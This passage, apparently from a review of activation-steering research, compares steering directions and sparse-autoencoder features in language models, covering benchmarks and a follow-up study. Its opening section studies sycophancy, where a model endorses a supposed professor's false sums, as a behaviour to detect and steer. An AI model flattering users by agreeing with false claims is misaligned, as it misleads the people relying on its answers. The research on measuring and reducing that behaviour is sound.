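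For sycophancy, by contrast, the attention direction steered best. In these texts, a sycophantic and a candid reply often differ only in the last word. The mean difference used for steering averaged over the whole reply, which dilutes that word. Bajwa and Poesio never steered with the last-token mean difference, which had detected sycophancy best. Pooling may therefore explain the reversal. They also used mean differences to choose the layers, which favours that method for all three behaviours.

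The two measures even contradicted each other. On false sums from a supposed professor, the mean difference at a strength of 1 lowered the NIE to −0.92 while raising rated sycophancy from about 1 to 9.42. Coherence fell to 4.17. At a strength of 2 the replies were completely incoherent. A study that measured only one of these effects would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others, and for someone who wants to change what a model writes, the ratings of its replies are the more relevant measure. (Each rating averages only 24 replies from one unvalidated judge.)

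Broken text can also pass an automatic check. *How Language Models Choose Sides* reports one setting in which 27.6% of outputs counted as following the system instruction, even though 98.3% of all outputs were repetition loops. The study therefore measured compliance only among intact outputs, where it was 13.2% without steering on four pairs of conflicting instructions.

The average of four logistic directions, one fitted to each pair of instructions, raised compliance to 0.530. At a lower strength, the average reached 0.395, while none of the four alone got above 0.26. Averaging probably cancels what is specific to each pair and keeps what the pairs share. The discriminant direction separated the classes best at that layer but raised compliance only to 0.156. The discriminant result agrees with Sadeghi and Becker, but the experiment also shows that logistic directions can steer well when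 averaged. It didn't test steering with a plain mean difference.

### Steering with sparse features

An SAE detects a feature with its encoder row, while steering uses the feature's decoder column, much like Haufe and colleagues' filter and pattern. Steering usually replaces feature *i*'s value *f*ᵢ with a chosen value α. If the SAE's reconstruction error is kept, this adds (α − *f*ᵢ) times the decoder column to the model's activation.

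In the steering half of Wu and colleagues' benchmark, a steered model is given ordinary instructions. A language model gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives 0. A method therefore can't score well by repeating the concept in broken sentences.

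Prompting the model to include the concept worked much better than steering with SAE features, and so did simpler baselines. The mean difference and the linear probe performed equally well at detection but steered the model differently.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark chose the SAE features badly. As in the detection half, it relied on Neuronpedia's descriptions of what each feature meant. They instead labelled features with the tags, such as "baseball", that people give their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the share of tokens on which the feature was active predicted the tag.

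They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and dropped features that did poorly on a score meant to predict steering ability. They then kept the 50 best matches per forum. For each match, they tried 20 values of α, chose one using some answers, and scored it on others. They say the original benchmark used one value for all features.

With the new procedure, SAE features in Gemma-2-9B steered about as well on several forums as the benchmark's LoRA baseline, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, but less well than prompting. Random features with their Neuronpedia descriptions scored about as poorly as in the original benchmark, so the procedure seems responsible for the improvement. It also worked at layer 17, which Jørgensen and Hansen hadn't used while developing it. Leaving out the steering-ability score made only a modest difference, and SAEs with a higher L0 did about as well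 as very sparse ones.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because LoRA was scored on the original benchmark's concepts, while SAE steering was scored on the new labels. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, probably because "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than many Neuronpedia descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the gap between SAE steering and prompting in the concept rating mostly closed, which easier labels alone may not explain. This comparison is better evidence for their procedure because both methods used the same labels.

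The task also differed, because the original benchmark fixed the concepts in advance, while this procedure looked for concepts that the SAE already represented well and kept only the best matches. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find no SAE feature that represents it well. A mean-difference direction needs only labelled examples of that concept, but Jørgensen and Hansen didn't test one on the new labels.
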